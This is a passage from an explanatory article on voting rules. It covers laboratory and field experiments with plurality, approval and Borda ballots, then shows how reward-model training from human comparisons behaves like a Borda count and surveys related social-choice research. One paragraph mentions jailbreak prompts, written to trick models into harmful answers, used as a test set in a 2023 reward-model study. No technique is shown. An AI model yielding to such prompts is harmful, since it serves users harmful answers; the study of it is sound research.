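The other two experiments took place online with British participants. In one, 2,400 people voted in two electorates of 1,200, one with the payoffs of Society 3 and the other with those of Society 4. In both electorates, a selfish option won under plurality and the equal option won under Borda. Under approval, the efficient option won in the Society 3 electorate, by 692 marks to 655 for the equal option, and the equal option won in the Society 4 electorate, by 725 to 677.

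In the other, 3,240 people voted in groups of 30. When the three interest groups were equal in size, the results closely matched those from Cologne. When Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier changed the sizes in Society 3 to 8, 9 and 13, selfish options won 93% of plurality elections, while the equal option won 60% of approval elections and 77% of Borda elections.

They present this as a success for the two alternative rules, but electing a compromise doesn't always raise welfare. With groups of those sizes, the largest group's selfish option yields 2,080 units in total, compared with 1,960 for the efficient option and 1,950 for the equal one, so electing a compromise lowered welfare by about 6%.

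Some voters also cared about more than their own earnings. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier asked the Cologne participants to rank the options and told them that a computer might pick one person's ranking, which alone would decide the outcome. This removed any reason to vote strategically. Between 10% and 17% ranked the efficient option above their own selfish option at least once, and 11% to 13% did so for the equal option. These preferences may have helped the compromises under every rule.

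### Where the experiments agree and clash

Every experiment that compared plurality with approval or Borda found that plurality was worse at avoiding a bad option or at electing a compromise. The results on how often voters manipulate Borda are less consistent. Only 19% to 27% of Kube and Puppe's fully uninformed voters submitted an insincere ranking, but more than half of the ballots in Granic's uninformed Borda groups were insincere. The most likely reason is that Granic's voters saw the totals after each election and could use them in the next.

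Bassi found fewer sincere votes under Borda than under plurality, but the Iowa majority voters voted sincerely more often under Borda (72% to 76% of ballots) than under plurality (60% to 62%). These results probably don't conflict, because how often people vote sincerely depends on the electorate's preferences as well as on the rule. In Iowa, sincere plurality voting made Blue win, so the majority had an unusually strong reason to abandon it.

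Manipulation did some harm under Borda. Blue could not have won in Iowa if everyone had ranked sincerely, but it won about a tenth of the elections, which was still less often than under the other two rules. In Society 2, insincere ballots helped. Sincere rankings would have produced a tie between two selfish options, but the efficient option won 38% of the time.

Borda also did best where the sincere winner had a large lead. The equal option won 97% of the elections in Society 1, where it led the next option by 12 points to 8, but 65% in Society 3, where it led by 14 to 12. A few strategic ballots can overturn a small lead, so a close Borda result among well-informed voters deserves less trust than a clear one.

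Under plurality, if voters know each other's preferences, a poll or a few earlier elections usually help the majority unite against its worst option, but are much less effective at helping it find a compromise. The Condorcet winner won only about half of the repeated plurality elections that Blais and colleagues ran, although the voters knew everyone's positions. Knowing the payoffs without seeing any results was not enough either, since the equal option got only 39% in Society 1.

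The first elections in Iowa are the most relevant to a single vote without a poll. Blue won two-thirds of them under plurality. None of these experiments reports a test of Granic's proposal to hold an approval or Borda poll before a plurality election.

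## Approval ballots tested beside real elections

In laboratory experiments, people care about an option because the experimenter pays them for it. To see how people fill in an approval ballot when the preferences are their own, researchers have asked voters in real elections to vote a second time. The second ballot lists the same candidates under a different voting rule and does not affect who wins. The two counts cover the same options and largely the same voters.

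### A professional society

In 1985, The Institute of Management Sciences (TIMS) mailed its members a test approval ballot along with the official ballot. Of the 1,851 members who returned the official ballot, 1,579 (85%) also returned the test ballot, which asked them to rank the candidates as well as mark the ones they approved of. The institute's office copied each member's official vote onto the test ballot. *An Experiment in Approval Voting* (Fishburn and Little, 1986) used these records to examine how each candidate's supporters judged the other candidates.

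Approval would have changed the result in two of the three contests. The first had three candidates for one post.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official votes (1,828 voters) | 166 | 827 | 835 |
| Approvals (1,567 voters) | 417 | 1,038 | 908 |

C won the official vote by 8, but B led the approval count by 130. Most of the difference arose because 43% of C's supporters also approved of B, while only 27% of B's supporters approved of C. This gave B about 310 extra approvals and C about 190. In their abstract, Fishburn and Little attribute the difference to A's supporters, 36% of whom approved of B and 23% of C, but A had so few supporters that this accounts for only about 20 approvals.

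B may have been the more acceptable candidate, or B's supporters may have been more reluctant to help their favourite's closest rival. The rankings don't show which explanation is right. Fishburn and Little estimated that B and C would have tied at 914 votes each in a head-to-head vote.

The contest with five candidates for two posts gives better evidence. Members could vote for two people, and the official order was B, A, D, C, E. The approval order was B, C, D, A, E, which matches the head-to-head order implied by the rankings. A had won the second post with the support of a cohesive minority. Only 14% of the members who didn't vote for A approved of A, compared with 23% for C.

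However, neither change was a clear case of a divided majority. In the journal version, Fishburn and Little (1988) called it surprising that neither was the type writers on approval voting usually emphasise. TIMS was nonetheless one of several societies that adopted approval voting for their real elections in 1987 and 1988, according to *Approval Voting in Scientific and Engineering Societies* (Brams and Fishburn, 1992).

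The test also gives some idea of how practical a Borda ballot would be. Among members who ranked anyone, 95% and 88% ranked every candidate in the two contests with three candidates, but only 69% did so when there were five.

### The French presidential elections of 2002 and 2012

If no candidate wins a majority in the first round of a French presidential election, the top two go to a run-off. In 2002, 16 candidates stood in the first round. The conservative Jacques Chirac came first, and the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly beat the Socialist Lionel Jospin to second place.

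Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten tested approval voting that day at six polling stations, one in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and five in the town of Orsay. They wrote to every registered voter a week earlier and set up their own booths and ballot boxes next to the official ones. *Lessons From In Situ Experiments during French Elections* (Laslier, 2009) reports that 2,597 of the 3,346 people who voted (78%) took part. The rate was 92% in the village and 76% in Orsay.

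The table gives the top four candidates' results from the researchers' 2003 paper, also called *Approval Voting*. The last column is the paper's estimate for the whole country.

| | Official first round, France | Approved in Gy | Approved in Orsay | Estimated approval, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chirac | 19.9% | 38.2% | 36.2% | 36.7% |
| Le Pen | 16.9% | 32.7% | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Jospin | 16.2% | 23.9% | 43.2% | 32.9% |
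| François Bayrou (centrist) | 6.8% | 23.4% | 35.2% | 27.1% |

The estimate needs a model, because nobody could match a person's approval ballot to their official vote. Laslier and Van der Straeten assumed that people vote only for a candidate they approve of. If they approve of several, they choose each with a probability proportional to that candidate's "lever", a measure of how well the candidate turns approval into votes. The levers that fitted the data best were 1.16 for Le Pen, 1 for Chirac, 0.73 for Jospin and 0.49 for Bayrou. Someone who approved of Chirac, Jospin and Bayrou would vote for them with probabilities of 45%, 33% and 22%. The researchers used the model to calculate the chance that a person who voted for one candidate also approved of another, and weighted these chances by the national result.

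Chirac stays first in the estimate, but Le Pen drops to third or fourth, and Bayrou's support is four times his official vote. Le Pen's fall is less certain than Bayrou's rise. It depends on using the model to extrapolate from two places to the whole country, and in Gy, where almost everyone took part, Le Pen came second on the approval ballots too. Bayrou's approval was at least three times his official vote in both places.

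This election did involve vote-splitting. Laslier's analysis suggests that many people who approved of Jospin voted for Jean-Pierre Chevènement, a minor candidate, and that this may have been the main direct reason Jospin missed the run-off, which Chirac won.

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2013) reports a repeat of the exercise in 2012, in which 2,340 of about 5,000 invited voters in three cities took part. The experiment tested approval voting and rules under which voters grade each candidate on a scale and the highest total wins. The official system favoured what the paper calls "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings, while the other rules favoured "inclusive" ones with support across much of the electorate. Baujard and colleagues attribute the difference to voters being able to support several candidates under the other rules, and to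 the two-round system encouraging a particular kind of strategic voting. A companion article, *Vote par approbation, vote par note*, found that the order of the candidates under approval still differed clearly from the official one after corrections for who took part, and that the difference was larger under grading.

### Two German towns

German voters usually cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party. Alós-Ferrer and Granić, in *Approval Voting in Germany*, tested approval ballots for both, first in the town of Messel during the 2008 state election in Hesse. About half of those who voted in person took part (967 of 1,909). The same candidate and the same party came first under both rules, but support for the smaller parties differed greatly. The Greens received 7% of the official party vote and 36% approval in the test.

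Self-selection can't explain all of this. The Greens won 130 official votes from everyone who voted in person, but 347 approvals from the half who took part in the test. Even if every Green voter took part, at least 217 participants, or 23%, approved of the Greens minutes after voting for someone else.

In Konstanz, during the 2009 federal election, approval would have changed the winner. Alós-Ferrer and Granić set up at six polling stations, where 1,431 of 2,879 voters took part. The table shows the party vote at those stations. (The approval rates for the first two parties follow from their shares of all the marks.)

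| | Official vote | Approved by |
|---|---|---|
| CDU (conservatives) | 28.6% | 41% |
| SPD (social democrats) | 21.9% | 47% |
| Greens | 20.1% | 58% |

The approval ballots reversed the official order of the three largest parties, and the Greens were the only party that most participants approved of. The vote for a local candidate had a similar result. Granic notes that a majority approved of the candidate who won on the approval ballots but had come third officially.

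Of these cases, Konstanz looks most like a divided majority, with the largest party ahead while its opponents split their votes. We can't confirm this without rankings, but the approval counts offer a partial check. If the ballots were sincere, anyone who marked the Greens and not the CDU prefers the Greens. The gap of about 17 points is therefore the Greens' lead over the CDU among participants who marked exactly one of the two. The CDU could still win a head-to-head vote if enough of the participants who marked both or neither prefer it.

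So could the half of the voters who didn't take part. They would have had to favour the CDU by about 16 points to put it level with the Greens, which is a large but possible margin. Konstanz also had a Green mayor, and the party was much stronger there than in the rest of Germany, according to Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2015), in *Political Space Representations with Approval Data*.

### How many options people mark

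The case for approval voting depends on people marking more than one option. The TIMS averages below leave out members who marked nobody.

| Contest | Options | Average marks per ballot | Ballots with one mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMS, first contest | 3 | 1.6 | 46% |
| TIMS, second contest | 3 | 1.6 | 54% |
| TIMS, two posts | 5 | 2.5 | 8% |
| France 2002 | 16 | 3.15 | 11% |
| Messel, candidates | 8 | 1.86 | – |
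| Messel, parties | 17 | 2.25 | – |

In Konstanz, participants marked about 2.6 parties each. Most people mark several options when the list is long, but the number of marks grows much more slowly than the list. Under the better-than-average rule for uninformed voters, someone with evenly spread opinions would mark eight of the 16 French candidates, but participants marked about three. They may have disliked most of the candidates or ignored those with no chance of winning.

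The French and German figures also differ, and nobody has established why. Alós-Ferrer and Granić suggest a cultural or psychological factor, or the extra effort of filling in two test ballots.

About half of the TIMS members marked only one of three options. Similarly, 44% of ballots in Granic's uninformed groups marked only the favourite of four. With so few extra marks, a divided majority could lose to a united minority. Suppose a majority is split evenly between two options and a minority of 40% supports a third. To defeat the minority's option, more than a third of the majority must mark both of theirs. If the minority is 45%, almost two-thirds must do so. In the first TIMS contest, about 35% of B's and C's supporters marked the other of the two. At that rate, a majority would barely defeat a minority of 40% and would lose to one of 45%. But B's and C's supporters had no strong common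 opponent, and a real divided majority would have more reason to mark both.

Voters almost always marked their approval ballots sincerely. In the five-candidate TIMS contest, only nine voters approved of a candidate but not of someone they had ranked higher.

### What a second ballot leaves open

These tests show that approval ballots can reveal broad support that first-choice counts miss. They provide less evidence about whether the approval winner is the best choice for the group, because an approval ballot doesn't record the voter's full preferences. The TIMS test did collect rankings, but only as members chose to report them. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners*, used a statistical model to infer rankings from approval ballots in seven elections. They concluded that approval outcomes reflected voters' preferences well, but this conclusion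 depends on how accurate the model is.

Participation is also voluntary, and people who decline may vote differently from those who take part. At one Orsay polling station, 88 people voted for Le Pen but only 63 approved of him on the test ballot, so at least 25 of his voters either skipped the test or didn't mark him. Because the test ballot doesn't affect the election result, people may also mark a small party as a gesture, or not bother to vote strategically.

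Artiga Gonzalez, Granic and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized choice in large-scale voting experiments*, ran an online experiment with 1,240 people representative of the Dutch population. The party that won the experimental vote received a donation to its campaign funds. Approval voting again shifted votes towards smaller parties, so the earlier results are less likely to have come only from self-selection or from votes having no consequences.

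A more basic limit of these results is that the participants knew something about each other's preferences. The public elections followed weeks of campaigning and polling, so participants knew roughly who the main contenders were and were more like Granic's informed groups than his uninformed ones. Their official votes were also partly strategic. Some of the Greens' hidden support in Messel may have come from people who preferred the Greens but thought a vote for them would be wasted. Voters without this information might give the Greens more first choices, which might narrow the gap between the two counts.

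### Binding elections in Fargo and St. Louis

No political election used approval voting when Alós-Ferrer and Granic wrote in 2015. Two American cities have since adopted it. Fargo, North Dakota, first used it for city elections in 2020, and St. Louis, Missouri, first used it for a non-partisan primary in 2021. In the St. Louis primary, voters mark as many candidates as they like, and the top two advance to a second election.

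In these elections, unlike in the field tests, the ballots count and every voter uses them. The elections therefore give better evidence of how many options people mark when something is at stake, although the second election in St. Louis changes the incentives. They are less useful for judging whether approval voting changes the winner, because the same voters cast no plurality ballot for comparison. As in the field tests, voters' true preferences are unobserved and campaigns inform the voters.

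North Dakota banned approval voting in 2025, which ended its use in Fargo. Missouri's 2024 constitutional amendment against ranked-choice voting included an exemption that covers St. Louis, which used approval voting again in its 2025 mayoral primary.

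## How training on human comparisons counts votes among AI responses

People who judge AI responses for training usually read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, rather than filling in a plurality, approval or Borda ballot. Developers combine many of these choices into one score per response, and the standard method amounts to a Borda count under idealised conditions.

### From comparisons to a trained model

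Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes several responses to each prompt, and raters compare them in pairs.

The developer then fits a **reward model**, a second model that gives each response a score. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of responses y and z, then

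chance that a rater prefers y to z = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A response whose score is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose score is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(k × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A weaker penalty makes k larger.

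The formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores and disagree only because their answers are noisy. If raters want different things, the fit still gives each response a single score, so it works as a voting rule whether or not anyone chose it as one. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can end up with a Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to weigh people's preferences.

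### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. Suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that each response can have any score, whatever the others have. Each member of a pair is an independent random draw, and D(z) is the probability of drawing response z. P(y,z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival:

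Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) × P(y,z).

A draw of y against itself counts as half a win. If all responses are equally likely to be drawn, this ranks them in the same order as the usual Borda points.

The fit minimises

loss = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) × D(z) × P(y,z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is

D(y) × Σ_z D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y,z)].

At the minimum this is zero for every response, and therefore

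Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side is the same strictly increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Suppose the five colour voters from earlier act as raters, three with Blue > Red > Green and two with Red > Green > Blue. The best-fitting scores are then 0.31 for Red, 0 for Blue and −1.24 for Green.

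| Contest | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Blue against Red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue against Green | 60% | 78% |
| Red against Green | 100% | 82% |

The fitted percentages are wrong for every contest, and they reverse the result between Blue and Red. But each colour's total is correct. Blue's two percentages add up to 120% in both columns, Red's to 140% and Green's to 40%, and these totals are proportional to their 6, 7 and 2 Borda points.

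The last training step can turn Red's small lead into a large one. If the original model gave the answers Red and Blue equally often, the trained model would give Red 1.4 times as often as Blue with k = 1 and 21 times as often with k = 10.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All three papers assumed that the formula describes how the choices are actually generated. Anderson and colleagues gave the result in roughly its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for AI training and tested it in a small simulation, where the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the options' average value.

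### What this means for a divided majority

If Granic's seven voters were raters, D would get the highest score, because it wins 14 of its 21 head-to-head votes. B, the Condorcet loser, would come third.

Plurality is prone to electing a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every rival in a head-to-head majority vote, but a sincere Borda count never elects one. Standard training never gives one the highest score either, however the developer chooses the pairs, provided that each response's score can vary freely and there is enough data. The highest-scoring response has a fitted chance of at least 50% against every rival. Its total fitted wins must equal its total actual wins, so it must win at least half of its comparisons, which a Condorcet loser cannot do.

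Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the link with Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose a rater wants X to come first and sees Y as its main rival. When asked to compare Y with Z, the rater can bury Y by picking Z, even if they prefer Y. But this only makes sense if the rater knows that Y is a strong rival and that X is also on the list, and a rater who sees two responses at a time may know neither.

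### Majority labels

Many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting and discard the size of the majority, according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues. Every P(y,z) then becomes 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beats. Ranking options by their number of head-to-head wins is called the **Copeland rule**. It always puts a Condorcet winner first.

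In the colour example, Blue beats both rivals, Red beats one and Green beats none, so the choice changes from Red to Blue. A routine data-cleaning step has replaced the Borda winner with the majority-rule winner, although the raters and their preferences are the same. The step is harmless with Granic's voters, since D beats all three rivals, and B now comes last.

Majority labels cause a technical problem for the theorem, which needs finite scores. Blue now wins every comparison, so raising its score always improves the fit and no finite score is best. The same problem arises whenever some group of responses wins every comparison with the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores (regularisation), which guarantees a unique finite solution. If all responses are equally common, the penalty only adds another term that increases with r(y), so the order of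 the responses still follows the Borda score computed from the labels.

In 2024, *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described reward-model training as similar to finding a Copeland winner. That description fits the paper's own example, in which preferences between two options are unanimous or evenly split, but not the 60–40 splits above. The example also illustrates a weakness of Copeland voting, that several options often tie for the most wins.

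When only one rater judges each pair, every label is also all-or-nothing. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that training on such labels respects pairwise majorities and ranks a Condorcet winner first. This result is less reassuring than it seems if the aim is to follow the wider population, because when 60% of people prefer Blue to Red, a single randomly chosen rater will pick Red 40% of the time.

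Developers can also change the voting rule by changing the loss function. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces one loss that approaches the Copeland rule and another that approaches the Kemeny rule. Both rules elect a Condorcet winner if there is one.

### Near-duplicates

A language model's responses to one prompt often include several versions of the same answer, which may differ only in wording, order or length. Exact copies are easy to merge, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

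Suppose the list gains Blue′, a paraphrase of Blue that all five raters rank directly below it. As with Navy earlier, Blue then overtakes Red, by 11 points to 9. Blue gains 5 points by beating Blue′ 5 to 0, while Red gains only 2 by losing to Blue′ 3 to 2. If only a share p of the raters prefers Blue to Blue′, Blue gets 6 + 5p points and wins if p is above 60%.

If raters split evenly between the versions of Blue, one extra version isn't enough for Blue to beat Red, but three are. With four versions on the list, each gets 13.5 points and Red gets 13. So the result can depend on how often the model happened to paraphrase an answer.

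Plurality has the opposite problem. Copies divide an answer's first choices, so Red wins if Blue's three supporters each prefer a different version.

Under approval voting, adding a near-copy of an option does no harm if voters mark every version they like and don't change their other marks. They can be relied on to keep their other marks only if they judge each option against a fixed standard. Suppose instead that voters mark everything better than average, as voters who know nothing about each other's preferences should. Blue's supporters value Blue at 100, Red at 55 and Green at 0. The average is 52, so they mark Red, which wins with marks from all five voters. Adding Blue′ at 99 raises the average to 64, so Blue's supporters stop marking Red, and the two versions of Blue lead with 3 marks each to Red's 2.

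In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) formalized the problem as a requirement that when a near-duplicate of a response is added, the two get almost the same score and the other responses' scores barely change. They proved that standard training violates this requirement and proposed a weighted fit that satisfies it. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other listed response. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the weights of the two responses compared. Responses in a crowded region get small weights, so a cluster of paraphrases counts for about as much as a single answer would.

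Suppose Red, Green and the original Blue each represent a third of the space, and Blue′ takes half of Blue's share. If raters split evenly between Blue and Blue′, the weighted Borda scores of Red, Green and Blue are the same as before Blue′ was added, and Red stays first. Blue overtakes Red only if more than 90% of raters prefer it to Blue′, compared with 60% without the weights.

The weights therefore don't help in the original example, where all five raters prefer Blue to its paraphrase. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that people's choices change only gradually as a response changes. Someone also has to choose a measure of distance between responses. A measure based on wording would wrongly treat two medical answers as near-duplicates if they differed only by the word "not".

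### When a formula ties the scores together

The Borda theorem applies when each response's score can be set independently. In practice, a reward model must also score responses that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Changing the weight of one feature then changes many scores at once, and training can violate **unanimity**, a property of every standard voting rule. Unanimity means that if all raters prefer one response to another, the preferred response scores higher.

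Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that unanimity can fail when the score is a weighted sum of features. In an invented example, raters care only about detail and warmth, and place some value on each extra unit of either. Response P is one unit more detailed than a basic response, and Q is three units warmer.

| | Extra detail | Extra warmth | Value of P | Value of Q |
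|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | +4 | +1 | +4 | +3 |
| 10% of raters | +1 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| 30% of raters | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Fitted formula | +0.85 | +0.41 | +0.85 | +1.22 |

Every rater prefers P to Q. But suppose the training data compare only responses that differ by one unit of either detail or warmth. The more detailed response wins 70% of the time and the warmer one 60%. The Bradley–Terry fit turns these shares into weights of 0.85 for detail and 0.41 for warmth, which give Q a higher score than P.

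The weights depend on how many raters want more detail or warmth, not on how much they want it. Adding direct comparisons of P and Q would help, but the fit would still get the pair wrong if raters saw it at most one-sixtieth as often as each of the other comparisons. If each response's score could be set independently, the developer could raise P's score without affecting any other response.

Ge and colleagues' proof covers a broad family of losses and holds even if every rater compares every pair. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that unanimity can still fail with more flexible scoring formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and a common type of neural network. For weighted sums, they could restore unanimity in an idealised setting by choosing pairs of responses that all differed by the same amount, with the differences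 spread evenly across all directions in the feature space.

Complete agreement is rare among many raters, so violations of unanimity may be rare too. The example is still worrying because the same mechanism could reverse a preference that 95% of raters share. The guarantee against Condorcet losers relied on scores that could be set freely, so it may not hold for a real reward model either. These proofs show that such errors are possible, but not how often they happen.

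### How much welfare the count can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how far training can fall short of the best result for the raters as a group. In their model, each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each rater. A rater prefers y to z with probability σ(β × (u(y) − u(z))), where u(y) is the value of y to that rater and β measures how reliably raters pick the response they value more. **Distortion** is the highest average value any choice could achieve, divided by the average value the method achieves. They look for the worst case over all populations.

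Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5, and about 19.9% of raters value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always picks A, while the majority picks it 38% of the time because it hardly cares, so every comparison splits exactly 50–50. If each rater makes only one comparison, no rule can tell A from the other responses, even though A's average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

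If the minority were slightly smaller, A would be the Condorcet loser but still the best choice for the group. So rejecting the Condorcet loser can lower welfare when a minority cares a great deal and the majority barely does.

The worst case for any rule that uses one comparison per rater is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many responses. This is close to β/2 if β is large. Gölz and colleagues proved that a method called Nash learning achieves this limit. For Borda they found a worst case of at least about β for large β, and at most the square of the expression above. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowered the upper limit for larger values of β to twice the expression, which almost closes the gap. The table uses whichever upper limit is lower.

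| β | Chance that a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst-case loss, Nash learning | Worst-case loss, Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | at most 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | at most 5.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | at most 10.0 |

So Borda's worst case is at most about twice as bad as the best possible worst case. This gap is moderate and doesn't grow with the number of responses.

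The penalty for moving away from the original model can make matters much worse. Suppose β is 5 again, and 97% of raters value three responses X, Y and Z at 0.2, 0 and 1. The other 3% value Y at 1 and the other two at 0. Z is the best response, but the original model almost never writes it, so the penalty keeps the trained model from writing it too. That leaves X and Y. X is worth 0.19 on average and Y 0.03, and 71% of raters would pick X in a direct comparison.

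If almost all comparisons involve Z, however, the scores of X and Y depend on how often each beats Z. X wins 3.2% of its comparisons with Z, and Y wins 3.6% because it has a few devoted supporters. Y therefore gets the higher score, and training moves the model towards Y, which nearly everyone considers worthless.

Gölz and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss under the penalty can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws, β doesn't limit the loss. Their example of exponential growth requires a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the model tends to write. They leave open how large the loss can be when the two match, so a developer who collects comparisons on the model's own typical responses may risk a much smaller loss.

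### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning is based on a voting rule that chooses a lottery, which gives each option a probability, instead of a single winner. The rule chooses a **maximal lottery**, which is one that no other lottery beats. One lottery beats another if an option drawn from the first gets more votes, on average, than an option drawn from the second in a head-to-head vote. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. For the five colour voters, it picks Blue, whether or not Green and Blue′ are on the list.

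Randomising only matters if there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose 100 raters have the following majority preferences:

- Red beats Blue by 60 to 40.
- Blue beats Green by 70 to 30.
- Green beats Red by 55 to 45.

Whichever colour a rule picks, a majority prefers another one. The maximal lottery picks Red with probability 4/7, Green with 2/7 and Blue with 1/7. Each colour's expected wins and losses against this lottery cancel out, so none beats it on average. Red gets the highest probability because the only colour that beats it does so narrowly. Borda would pick Blue, the colour the lottery picks least often, because Blue gets 110 votes across its two contests, compared with 105 for Red and 85 for Green.

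Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a language model. The developer fits a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, without giving each response a single score. The developer then trains the language model against versions of itself, aiming for a mix of responses that no other version would beat more than half of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this method approximates a maximal lottery. In their controlled experiments, it followed majority preferences and handled cycles better than standard training did.

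Gölz and colleagues found that its worst-case loss stays at the limit in the table even with a penalty for moving away from the original model, when compared with models that have moved no further from the original. In the example with Z, it would favour X because it uses the direct comparison between X and Y.

Maximal lotteries ignore exact duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that near-duplicates, even extremely close ones, can change the probabilities. Also, when majorities form a cycle, a model trained this way gives different answers to people who ask the same question. That seems fine for poem topics, but less so for rules about when to refuse a request.

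### What richer questions recover

A single comparison doesn't show how strongly a rater feels. If raters split evenly between two responses, they may all be nearly indifferent, or two equal groups may have strong and opposite preferences. Asking each rater a second question can help distinguish these cases, because a rater's first answer predicts the second if the group is polarised, but hardly does so if the raters are nearly indifferent.

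In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a developer can learn by asking each rater one or two questions. They assume that a response's value to each rater is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can ask about any combination of features. Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average value, but not to learn how unequally its benefits are spread. Two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences in the population, as is one graded question that asks whether the rater strongly prefers a response.

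This is consistent with Gölz and colleagues' proof that one comparison per rater can't reliably find the best response, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues put every rater's feature weights on the same overall scale, which rules out a population where a minority cares intensely and everyone else hardly cares. Whether one comparison is enough depends on whether real raters differ this way in how strongly they care.

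To link two answers, a developer only has to record that they came from the same person. Datasets usually omit this, so developers could gain a lot of information with little extra work. Other work that Halpern and colleagues review uses a rater's choice of the best of three responses, or the time the rater takes to decide, as further evidence of how strong a preference is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on ordinary comparisons to predict a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that raters disagree or use different standards. They tested the model on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. They also used "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a model into harmful answers.

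A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. A model trained only on the harm comparisons did so on 4% but was useless for judging helpfulness. The new method predicts a range of scores for each response. Judging responses by the bottom of that range cut the rate to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. These results are from 2023, and nobody in that study trained a chatbot on the new scores.

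### Borda as a compromise rule

The main argument for a Borda-like count is that it favours responses most people find acceptable over divisive ones. Developers often want this when a model gives everyone the same answer.

Borda also does well on average. *Optimal Voting* (2026) cites a proof by Apesteguia and colleagues that Borda gives the highest expected welfare among rules that assign fixed points to each place in a ranking. It also cites experiments in which Borda did much better than other rules when voters preferred options close to their own position. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar result for training. If the values raters place on a response vary randomly around its average, in the same pattern for every response, the fitted scores rank responses by their average value.

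Borda does less well in worst-case results, which even favour plurality when voters submit exact rankings. Suppose each voter's values for m options add up to 1. A plurality winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters and worth at least 1/m to each of them, so its average value is at least 1/m². A Borda winner may be nobody's favourite and worth almost nothing to anyone, so its worst-case loss has no limit. Gölz and colleagues treat this as a reason to distrust the measure, because few theorists would recommend plurality. The objection is reasonable, but the result does show that a compromise rule relies on second choices being worth something.

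Critics add that Borda can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A chatbot that always gives the least objectionable answer may satisfy no one. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways around this, including training separate reward models for different views and choosing among them for each user. These methods avoid a compromise when users can get different answers, but not when a developer must set one policy for everyone.

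Borda can also give too little weight to a minority with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which seriously harms the few who need it. Majority labels wouldn't help, because most users prefer responses that leave the grant out. Scores that reflected the strength of each preference would help, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

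## Public exercises in which people rate AI responses and principles

Since 2023, developers have also asked members of the public which rules a model should follow, or which of several answers to a sensitive question is best. These exercises are much closer to a ballot than training comparisons are, where raters judge whatever responses a developer sends them and their choices affect the model only through a fitted score. Most people answer once and learn little about how others answered, so the exercises are real-world examples of voting under preference uncertainty.

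### Collective Constitutional AI

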